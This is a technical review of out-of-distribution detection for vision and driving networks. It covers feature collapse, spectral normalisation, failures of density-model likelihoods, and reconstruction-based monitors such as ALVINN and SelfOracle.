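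In all, the researchers analysed 270 people's answers across 12 image experiments. They found the same pattern in networks that had learned without category labels and in speech networks. In the speech experiments, participants had to identify one of 793 words.

A monitor that compared late-stage features with those recorded from ordinary photographs would probably have accepted this noise. The match was only approximate, but the difference was small compared with the differences among ordinary photographs, and any usable threshold has to allow for those.

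Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too. The information a network discards therefore depends partly on quirks of its own design and training. A second network may keep some of that information, which is one argument for having the monitor use features from a separate model.

Adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training images, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers hardened against small changes became more likely to overlook changes in what the image showed. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments tested different things. Feather's team started from noise, whereas Jacobsen's team looked for small changes that alter the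 right answer. A network that has learned to ignore small changes in general may also ignore a small one that matters, such as a distant pedestrian.

Feather and colleagues also compared 26 vision networks on two standard tests with distorted or unusual images. The metamers of networks that did well on these tests were not more recognisable (the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17). A good score on foggy test images is therefore weak evidence that the features keep everything a monitor might need.

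All these images were artificial, and a camera on a road is very unlikely to record noise that has the features of a bear. The experiments show that the blind spots exist and are large, but not how often ordinary images fall into them.

### Feature collapse

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 ordinary pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95. This failure occurs at the output, while the corresponding failure at z is feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs land among the features of training examples.

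*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows how different inputs can produce the same features, using a network trained to separate two clusters of points on a plane. Only one direction distinguishes the clusters, and the network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line. A point from a region with no training data ended up on top of one of the clusters.

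Their main interest was in models that feed learned features to a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions become less certain as an input gets further from the training examples. This is just what a monitor needs, but the method measures distance between features, so it cannot register a difference that the extractor has removed. Training can even encourage the removal. Once the model fits the data well, it can still reduce its penalty by shrinking the term

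log |K + σ²I|

where K holds the similarity between every pair of training examples and σ² is the noise level. This term falls as the features of different examples become more alike.

They then trained two such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the models' uncertainty could separate new photographs of this kind from pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.498 for one model, about the same as chance, and 0.876 for the other. With a constraint on the feature extractor, both reached about 0.96.

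The constraint probably accounts for only a small part of this large improvement, because the network changed too. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older design, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. An ordinary Wide ResNet, with neither the constraint nor a Gaussian process, scored 0.932.

### Extractors that preserve distance

The constraint requires distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′,

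L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

with L₁ greater than zero. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. The left half rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The right half stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge jump in the features. The extractor z = x₁ + x₂ fails the left half, since no positive L₁ works when the distance between features is zero.

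Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combined two existing techniques to get this property in a method they call SNGP. One is the residual connection, which adds the input of a block of layers back to its output:

h(x) = x + g(x)

Suppose that g changes by at most α times as much as its input, with α below 1. It then cannot cancel the whole change in x:

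‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) ‖x − x′‖

The other technique, spectral normalisation, keeps g within this limit. At every training step, software estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector. If that factor exceeds a chosen value c, the software scales the weights down.

For n blocks in a row, L₁ is (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ is (1 + α)ⁿ. This guarantee can be very weak. With twelve blocks and α = 0.5, the network could shrink one difference to 1/4,096 of its original size and stretch another to about 130 times its original size while staying within these bounds.

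Image networks don't meet even these conditions in practice. The proof requires a stretching factor below 1, but van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They also acknowledge that the steps that shrink the image are not bi-Lipschitz.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), which also uses a value of 3, tries to reduce this second problem. In a standard residual network, the connection around a shrinking step keeps one value from each block of four and skips the other three. The paper's network averages all four instead. This is an improvement, but like z = x₁ + x₂, the average stays the same if one pixel gets brighter and its neighbour gets darker by the same amount.

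It also matters which distance the network preserves. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that spectral normalisation works with the ordinary pixel distance, which is a poor guide to meaning. Liu and colleagues had already argued that the two limits together usually lead a network to preserve meaningful differences. That may happen in practice, but the inequality does not require it. A distant pedestrian changes few pixels, so the inequality guarantees only a small change in z.

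### How much the constraint helps

Mukhoti and colleagues simplified the method. Their version, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each category's features. It counts an input as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under these distributions. They also ran the test without spectral normalisation, which gives the cleanest comparison.

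| Network | Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.893 | 0.896 |

Normalisation raised scores by between 0 and 0.05. On house numbers, the Wide ResNet without normalisation scored about 0.07 higher than VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Residual connections may therefore matter more than normalisation, although the two networks also differ in other ways. On ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of full-size photographs, DDU scored only 0.59 to 0.63 with two residual networks.

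Liu and colleagues also found modest gains from adding spectral normalisation to a network that already ended in a Gaussian process. A related detection score rose from 0.976 to 0.990 on house numbers, and from 0.887 to 0.905 on the harder CIFAR-100 images. The complete method, SNGP, took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network, but far less than the 38.1 for an ensemble of ten. However, when Mukhoti's team tested SNGP on house numbers, its AUROC was 0.940, slightly below the 0.944 from an ordinary network's output probabilities.

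Images of house numbers also bear little resemblance to road scenes in fog. Postels and colleagues ran tests closer to driving, using gradually increasing image corruptions, street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and simulated changes in driving conditions, to see whether a method's uncertainty rose as the network made more mistakes. Many of the methods did poorly, even though they were good at detecting unfamiliar images, and the strength of some constraints was only weakly related to performance on either test. The poor results are a serious problem for input monitoring because fog and failing light usually develop gradually.

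Later work has not supported the strong version of the claim. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that spectral normalisation made little difference. For an ordinary ResNet-18, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.945 without it and 0.941 with it.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two kinds of feature collapse under an existing training penalty and proposes a modified one. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), training on a single domain produces a particularly severe collapse, in which the features vary along only a few directions. If this holds generally, a network trained only on chest X-rays or motorway scenes may be especially hard to monitor through its own features.

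*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing each category's features closer together made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, contrary to the assumption that tighter clusters help. Combining features from several scales worked better. This fits the metamer results, in which the early stages lost much less information than the late ones.

Spectral normalisation is still the standard remedy for feature collapse. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field published in November, presents it as preventing the problem. The experiments support only the weaker claim that it adds little computation and sometimes helps a little, mostly in tests on small photographs.

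### When the loss matters for safety

However, recognition works because networks discard information. A car is the same car in sun and in shade, and a network whose features changed with every change of light would need examples of every car in every light. Monitors benefit too, because features that don't depend on the colour of the sky cause no false alarms at sunset.

This is a good argument about the output but a weaker one about the features. The reversible network was about as accurate as common networks of its time, and it discarded nothing until the last step. Recognition therefore requires the output to leave out some of the variation between images, but earlier layers can keep it. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may work like this, keeping an object's identity and its pose in separate directions of the same representation. They think training on several tasks at once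 might encourage networks to do the same. This is speculative, but if true, it would be a reason to train a driving network to estimate visibility as well as steer.

Two images with the same z get the same output. If that output is right for both, the lost information does no immediate harm. If the right answers differ, the output is wrong for at least one of the images, and a monitor of z cannot identify which.

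A lane-keeping network might learn to follow the guard rail and ignore the painted lines, because the two run parallel on nearly every road in its training data. At roadworks, temporary lines lead away from the rail. If the features depend only on the rail, they look normal, and the car steers into the closed lane without an alarm. Objects outside the training categories carry a similar risk. Sena Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog crossing the road when the network's categories do not include dogs. Training on those categories does little to produce features that would distinguish a dog.

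Thin fog is less clear-cut. The driving output may still be correct when the features omit the signs of fog, but the car loses time in which it could have slowed down or warned the driver. A monitor that reads z may respond only when the fog affects the features used for driving, and by then the driving output may already be going wrong.

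## Density models that rated unfamiliar images as more likely

A monitor can avoid the blind spots in a network's features by using the raw inputs instead. It can estimate from the training data how probable each input is, and reject the improbable ones. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Industry was reluctant to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop saw novel inputs as an important source of errors. He demonstrated the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines, which carry a mixture of oil, water and gas (*Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines*, 1995).

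### The threshold rule

The method needs a density model, which learns from the training data to assign a probability density p(x) to every possible input x. The monitor rejects x when

p(x) < λ

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) say that the threshold λ is commonly set so that a fixed share of ordinary data, such as 95%, passes.

The rule has a sound justification under one assumption. Suppose that a fraction α of inputs are novel, and that novel inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs with a constant density c. By Bayes' rule, x is more likely to be novel than familiar when

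α c > (1 − α) p(x), that is, when p(x) < α c / (1 − α)

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that under the same assumption p(x) also gives the highest possible AUROC. But if x is an image, an even spread over all possible pixel values is almost entirely static, so the guarantee covers a camera that outputs random noise but not fog or an overturned lorry.

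For images, the rule also had to wait for good enough density models. These arrived in the 2010s, and researchers could then test it.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained three kinds of density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, a set of images of house numbers. Each image in both sets consists of 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

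- PixelCNN predicts each number from the ones before it, and log p(x) is the sum of the log probabilities of all 3,072 predictions.
- Glow is a reversible network f that turns images into Gaussian noise. Its density is log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where p_z is the density of the noise and the last term accounts for how much f stretches the space around x.
- A variational autoencoder compresses the image and rebuilds it, and gives only an approximate density.

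Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / 3,072, so a lower figure means a more likely image. Glow gave an average of 3.464 to new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 to images of house numbers, which were absent from its training data. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference of 1.075 comes to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density.

The rule worked when the datasets were swapped: a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. But it failed on other pairs of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new clothing pictures (1.833 versus 2.958 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely), and a model trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces.

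PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder failed in the same way. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Choi, Jang and Alemi independently reported the same failure in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018).

Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, scoring 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. This is a problem for car cameras, because a lens covered in mud or snow produces a nearly blank image, which Bishop's rule would accept more readily than a clear view of the road.

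### Why the densest point is not a typical one

High density and frequent occurrence are different things when an input has thousands of dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian distribution with d = 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Its log density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

At the centre, ‖x‖² is zero. For a random sample, it is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072. The natural log of the density is therefore about 3,072 / 2 = 1,536 higher at the centre, which makes the density there about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample.

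Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because the region there has so little volume. Nearly all of them lie about √3,072, or 55, from it. Halving that distance raises the density by a factor of e¹¹⁵², but halving a ball's radius cuts its volume by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about e²¹²⁹. The chance that a sample falls within half the usual distance is therefore less than one in 10⁴²⁴.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that the same thing happens with images. They call the region where samples fall the typical set. It consists of the inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average, and it need not include the densest points. As evidence, they note that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images resembling house numbers, even though it assigns a higher likelihood to house numbers than to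 its training data.

### What the models respond to

The Gaussian example shows that an input can have a high density without being typical, but it doesn't explain why images of house numbers fall in the dense region. That depends on which properties of an image raise its likelihood, and the experiments suggest that these are rather crude.

One is contrast. Nalisnick and colleagues compared how much pixel values vary in the two datasets. In the three colour channels the variances were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, while the average pixel values were similar. For a simplified Glow model, they derived an approximate difference in average log likelihood:

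(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the differences in variance, the α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise. The squares can't be negative, so the house numbers get a higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The derivation is approximate and assumes equal averages, but it implies that lowering contrast should raise the likelihood. When they tested this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both datasets rose. Fog also reduces contrast, so a density monitor might well rate a foggy frame as more likely than a clear one.

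Another explanation is that the models rate simpler images as more likely. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) started with random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every step. They then measured complexity by the size of the image file after lossless compression. Across their datasets, the correlation between file size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone would therefore have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the density model did.

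Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked at individual pixels and found that the likelihood in their PixelCNN++ model of clothing pictures depended mostly on the empty background. The likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image. Since log p(x) is a sum over pixels, large plain areas dominate it. In a driving frame those areas would be sky and tarmac, and a distant pedestrian would hardly affect the total.

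### Three repairs

Ren and colleagues tried to cancel the background. They trained a second model, p₀, on copies of the training images in which they had replaced a share of the pixels at random, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics largely intact. The new score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels out of the difference, leaving only the evidence about the objects. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.931. The gain was much smaller on short DNA sequences from bacteria, where the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. The researchers needed examples of unfamiliar data to choose the share of pixels to replace, and for CIFAR-10 they used greyscale copies of the photographs. They report that simulated examples can be used instead.

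Serrà and colleagues subtract the complexity directly. Let L(x) be the compressed size of the image in bits per dimension. Their score, which is higher for more suspicious images, is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

A compressor is in effect a very general density model, since it assigns short codes to the images it treats as probable. This score is therefore also a likelihood ratio, and it needs no second network. The table gives the methods' AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

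| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

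The raw likelihood detects random noise perfectly, and the justification for Bishop's rule covers this case. Reversing the rule to reject high densities would catch the blank images but miss the noise. The correction catches both, but it helps little with photographs of other everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), which differ from the training data more in content than in complexity.

The typicality test in the 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues rejects densities that are too high as well as too low. It takes a batch of M inputs and rejects the whole batch if

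| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set ε, the researchers drew many batches of ordinary images and chose a value that nearly all of them passed. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, while rejecting about 1% of ordinary batches.

The test was much weaker when the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped. With a model trained on ImageNet, it rejected only 20% of batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, and 74% of batches of 25. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected about 20% of batches of CIFAR-100 images, even with 150 images in each. A model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost exactly the same likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. The typical set is therefore only part of the explanation, because entirely unfamiliar inputs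 can have typical densities.

Batches are practical for a camera, since ten frames take only a third of a second. But consecutive frames are not independent, so their average varies almost as much as a single frame does. A threshold set on independent images would therefore cause many more false alarms on video.

### Is the model wrong, or the question?

One explanation for these failures is that the models estimate the density badly, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). The explanation is intuitive. A house number almost never appears among photographs of animals and vehicles, so its true density under that distribution should be close to zero, and a model that rates it highly has made a mistake.

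*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a small example to show how a density model can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely. Suppose the data form two tight clusters, at −1 and +1, and the model is a single Gaussian. The best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the model assigns its highest density to 0, where there are no data. A network fitted to thousands of photographs may similarly assign high density to many regions that contain no data.

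Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would not settle the matter, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), no information is lost, but the density becomes

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

(in many dimensions, the determinant of the derivatives replaces f′). Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

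Suppose an input is a single brightness value x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. A bright value of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a dark value of 0.1 has density 0.2, so the dark value looks more anomalous if low density is the criterion. Recording the brightness as z = x⁴ instead changes the density to 2x / 4x³ = 1 / 2x², which is about 0.6 for the bright value and 50 for the dark one. The ranking reverses, even though x and z contain the same information and both densities are correct. With z = x², every value has a density of 1, so density can't rank them.

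Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, a change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform. In those coordinates, the typicality test also accepts every input. Other changes of coordinates can produce any ranking of inputs by density.

The choice of image format partly determines which inputs a monitor rejects, even though the format and its coordinates stay fixed while the car is moving. For example, cameras commonly store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and a density model of the raw light measurements could rank the same frames differently from a model of the stored values. Järve and colleagues accept that density depends on the space, but conclude more hopefully that it can work well in a suitable one.

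The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues avoids this objection because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the ratio depends on the background model, so the engineer still makes an assumption about what anomalies look like by choosing that model. Bishop's rule is also a ratio of this kind, with a constant density in place of the background model.

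Both explanations can be true, since a model can be inaccurate and the rule also arbitrary. But we would expect better density models to gradually solve the problem only if poor estimation were its main cause.

### Diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models, which now generate many of the most realistic artificial images, offer a partial test. They learn to remove noise from training images at many noise levels. They can also assign a likelihood to a new image by following a path from the image to pure noise and adding up how much the space stretches along the way.

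*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared 13 detectors on every pairing of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity faces, with each dataset in turn as the familiar one. The raw likelihood from a diffusion model averaged an AUROC of 0.584. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, it scored 0.545, so the ranking was no longer reversed but was barely better than chance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) also notes that exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitations as earlier likelihoods.

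This is some evidence that better models will not be enough, though a model that generates convincing pictures may still estimate densities poorly. The older corrections do not transfer reliably either. In the same comparison, the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues averaged 0.576, slightly worse than no correction. Goodier and Campbell had more success with a correction designed for diffusion models in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023).

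The best recent detectors use a diffusion model but not its likelihood. Several measure how accurately the model restores an image from a noisy copy, and the best of these averaged 0.817. This method can fail in the same way as likelihood, since a simple image may be easy to restore even if the model wasn't trained on anything like it.

DUO therefore adds a second measurement. It nudges the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions v and records how much the features φ inside the diffusion model change:

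r = (φ(x + δv) − φ(x − δv)) / 2δ

It then adds up the three strongest independent patterns of change. A large total suggests an unfamiliar image. DUO puts this total and the restoration error on a common scale and takes a weighted average, using only familiar images to choose the weights. Its average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method. It scored 0.986 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. On larger images of human faces, with animal faces and microscope pictures as the unfamiliar data, it averaged 0.999.

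DUO did poorly on some datasets despite its average score. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it scored 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.544 on celebrity faces. It takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, so it could check only about one frame in nine from a camera running at 30 frames a second. That rate might be enough to detect fog, but not a sudden hazard. Another method in the comparison needed 191 seconds per image.

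DUO's second measurement uses learned features, but they come from the diffusion model rather than the network being monitored. Järve and colleagues instead fitted a diffusion model to a classifier's own features. When the unfamiliar images were fairly similar to CIFAR-10, the diffusion model's two likelihood scores had AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.894, close to the 0.906 of the best established method in their comparison. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 categories of larger photographs, the AUROCs fell to 0.522 and 0.591. A plain Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.709, so the researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for the harder dataset.

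## Driving networks checked by reconstructing the camera image

The best recent diffusion detectors reconstruct an image and measure the error in the reconstruction. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University did something similar on a moving vehicle in the early 1990s. His network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), steered the university's Navlab test vehicle using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. Each trained network handled one kind of road, so he needed a way to detect when a network was on the wrong kind.

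### Rebuilding the road from the steering network

The driving network had 960 inputs, a small layer of hidden units (its features z) and 30 outputs for steering directions. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes a version in which the hidden units also feed a second set of 960 outputs, one for each pixel. A person drove a quarter to half a mile in about three minutes. The network learned from several hundred images both to give the driver's steering direction and to reproduce the image it had just received.

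The network has far fewer hidden units than pixels, so the hidden units can encode only what recurs in the training images, mainly the position and orientation of road edges and lane markings. The rebuilt image is close to the real one on roads like those the network was trained on, but it is wrong if the road has an extra lane, which the hidden units cannot encode well.

Pomerleau scored the match between the real image I and the rebuilt image R by their correlation:

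ρ(I, R) = (mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R)) / (σ_I σ_R)

Here I × R multiplies the images pixel by pixel, and each σ is the standard deviation of one image's pixel values. A perfect match gives 1, and he called 1 − ρ the reconstruction error. He preferred this to pixel distance because overall brightness and contrast can vary even on a familiar road. If I is (1, 2, 3, 4) and R is (11, 12, 13, 14), the pixel distance is 20 but ρ is 1. The drawback is that a thin, even haze, which mainly lowers contrast, may hardly change the score.

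The score uses the image as well as z, so it can detect changes that a monitor using only z would miss. In the earlier example, the extractor was z = x₁ + x₂ and the haze x₃ was 0 throughout training. Any model that learned to reconstruct the input from z will therefore set x₃ to 0, and when the haze reaches 900, the reconstructed value will be off by 900.

He tested the score with a network trained for one lane, on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error, measured as the difference between the network's turn and a person's. The result is impressive but comes from one short run. Both errors jumped when the road widened, and a shared jump can produce a high correlation even if the errors have little relation to each other before and after it.

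Pomerleau ran networks for different roads in parallel and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. With this method, the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. It also slowed down as the error rose, which is much less disruptive than an emergency stop when the alarm is false. Because each network's error can be interpreted without comparing it with the others, high errors from all of them would show that none suited the road.

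Pomerleau's main worry was that the hidden units now had to encode everything in the image, including things that don't matter for steering. He had not seen this make the steering worse. He suggested giving the reconstruction its own hidden units if it did, but left open whether the score would then still predict steering errors.

### A separate autoencoder

Many later monitors have gone further and given the reconstruction its own network. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the image x into a short code and a decoder that turns the code into a rebuilt image x̂. Engineers train it on the same images as the driving network and use the average squared error over all n pixel values as the score:

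e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / n

This is convenient because they can add the autoencoder to any driving network without changing or even inspecting the network. But a low score now shows only that the image resembles the autoencoder's training images, and is no longer evidence about what the driving network retained. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this as the main criticism of one such monitor, whose only link to the driving network is the shared training set. In the earlier example of the lane keeper that follows the guard rail, a separate autoencoder may reconstruct both the rail and the painted lines perfectly and raise no alarm.

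The approach can still work well when the environment is simple and falling back does little harm. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used it on a robot that navigated by camera. In familiar surroundings, the robot relied on its neural network and travelled 50% faster than a cautious baseline policy. When the autoencoder flagged an image as novel, the robot returned to the cautious policy, under which it could safely collect training data. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of reconstruction errors on the training images, which implies false alarms on about 1% of familiar images. A false alarm only slowed the robot down, and its hallway-like surroundings were much more uniform than a road.

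Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, returned to something like Pomerleau's design. A variational autoencoder encodes an image as a range of possible codes, so the decoder can produce several slightly different versions. Theirs compressed each frame from 39,600 numbers to 25, one of which was the steering command. The score was

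D = average over pixels of |x − mean(x̂)| / s(x̂)

where the mean and the standard deviation s come from 20 rebuilt versions of the frame.

They trained it on daytime driving around Boston and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of training scores. It flagged 97% of night frames and every frame from a malfunctioning camera. By definition, the threshold also flags 5% of the daytime training frames, which is far too many at video frame rates. Night is also an easy case, and this test did not measure whether the score rose with steering error, as Pomerleau's had.

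The shared code made steering slightly worse, the kind of effect Pomerleau feared. The steering loss on new data was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary steering network. The rebuilt images were most uncertain around nearby vehicles, the horizon and roadside snow, which the paper lists among the "less meaningful details" that 25 numbers cannot hold. That description may be fair for following a lane, but not for avoiding a collision. Because D divides each pixel's error by its uncertainty, an error near another vehicle will also tend to count for less in D.

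### Warnings before a simulated crash

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether a monitor could predict that a car would crash or leave the road, rather than using night frames as a proxy for danger. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitored three driving networks, including NVIDIA's, as they drove simulated cars on three tracks at up to 30 miles per hour. They trained the autoencoders on normal driving, then ran 72 simulations, most of them with darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination.

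SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In the paper's example, the average error is 0.038. A threshold of 0.056 would flag 5% of normal frames, and 0.065 would flag 1%. SelfOracle compares the average of the last few errors with the threshold, so one odd frame has less effect.

The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in the window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table shows the results at the 5% threshold. DeepRoad is an earlier method that compares features from a general image classifier.

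| Method | AUROC | Misbehaviours caught | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Next-frame predictor | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving alongside the 77% detection rate, but the detailed results show a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, or about one false alarm a minute. At the stricter threshold, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.2%, or about one every 25 minutes, and detection fell to 56%. In altered conditions at the looser threshold, only 405 of 1,432 alarms came before a misbehaviour. Some of the others were arguably reasonable, since a driver might want a warning about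 heavy rain even if the car gets through it.

The next-frame predictor, which predicts each image from the ones before it, shows why AUROC can mislead. It ranked the windows almost as well as the variational autoencoder but caught only 10% of the misbehaviours, because few of its errors exceeded the threshold set from normal driving.

Stocco and Calzana report that SelfOracle gave warnings up to six seconds ahead, and that these were only slightly worse than later ones. They caution that this may be partly due to the tracks, where the weather changed gradually and the images contained anomalies nearly all the time. SelfOracle may therefore have been detecting bad weather in general rather than signs of a particular crash. Detecting bad weather is still useful, but the results give little evidence about whether SelfOracle can warn of hazards that appear suddenly.

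### Adding up evidence over frames

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked on a shorter time scale. In their simulation, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to brake for a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, using a network that estimated the distance from camera images. They trained both the network and the monitor on scenes with rain levels between 0 and 20 out of 100.

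The monitor starts by having a variational autoencoder produce ten versions of the current frame. For each version k, it compares the squared error with the errors on 2,040 ordinary images kept aside for calibration:

pₖ = (number of calibration images with an error at least as large) / 2,040

It then combines the ten values into one score:

M = log ∫₀¹ Πₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

The score M is high only if many of the ten p-values are small. It is about −1.6 if all ten are 0.5, 7.7 if all are 0.05, and 19 if all are 0.01.

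Cai and Koutsoukos treat the ten p-values as independent for ordinary frames, which seems doubtful. All ten versions come from the same frame and share whatever is odd about it. An ordinary frame whose error is in the top 5% could therefore score 7.7 or more by itself, and such frames are common. The monitor needs some protection against them, and it gets this by accumulating the scores:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + M(t−1) − δ)

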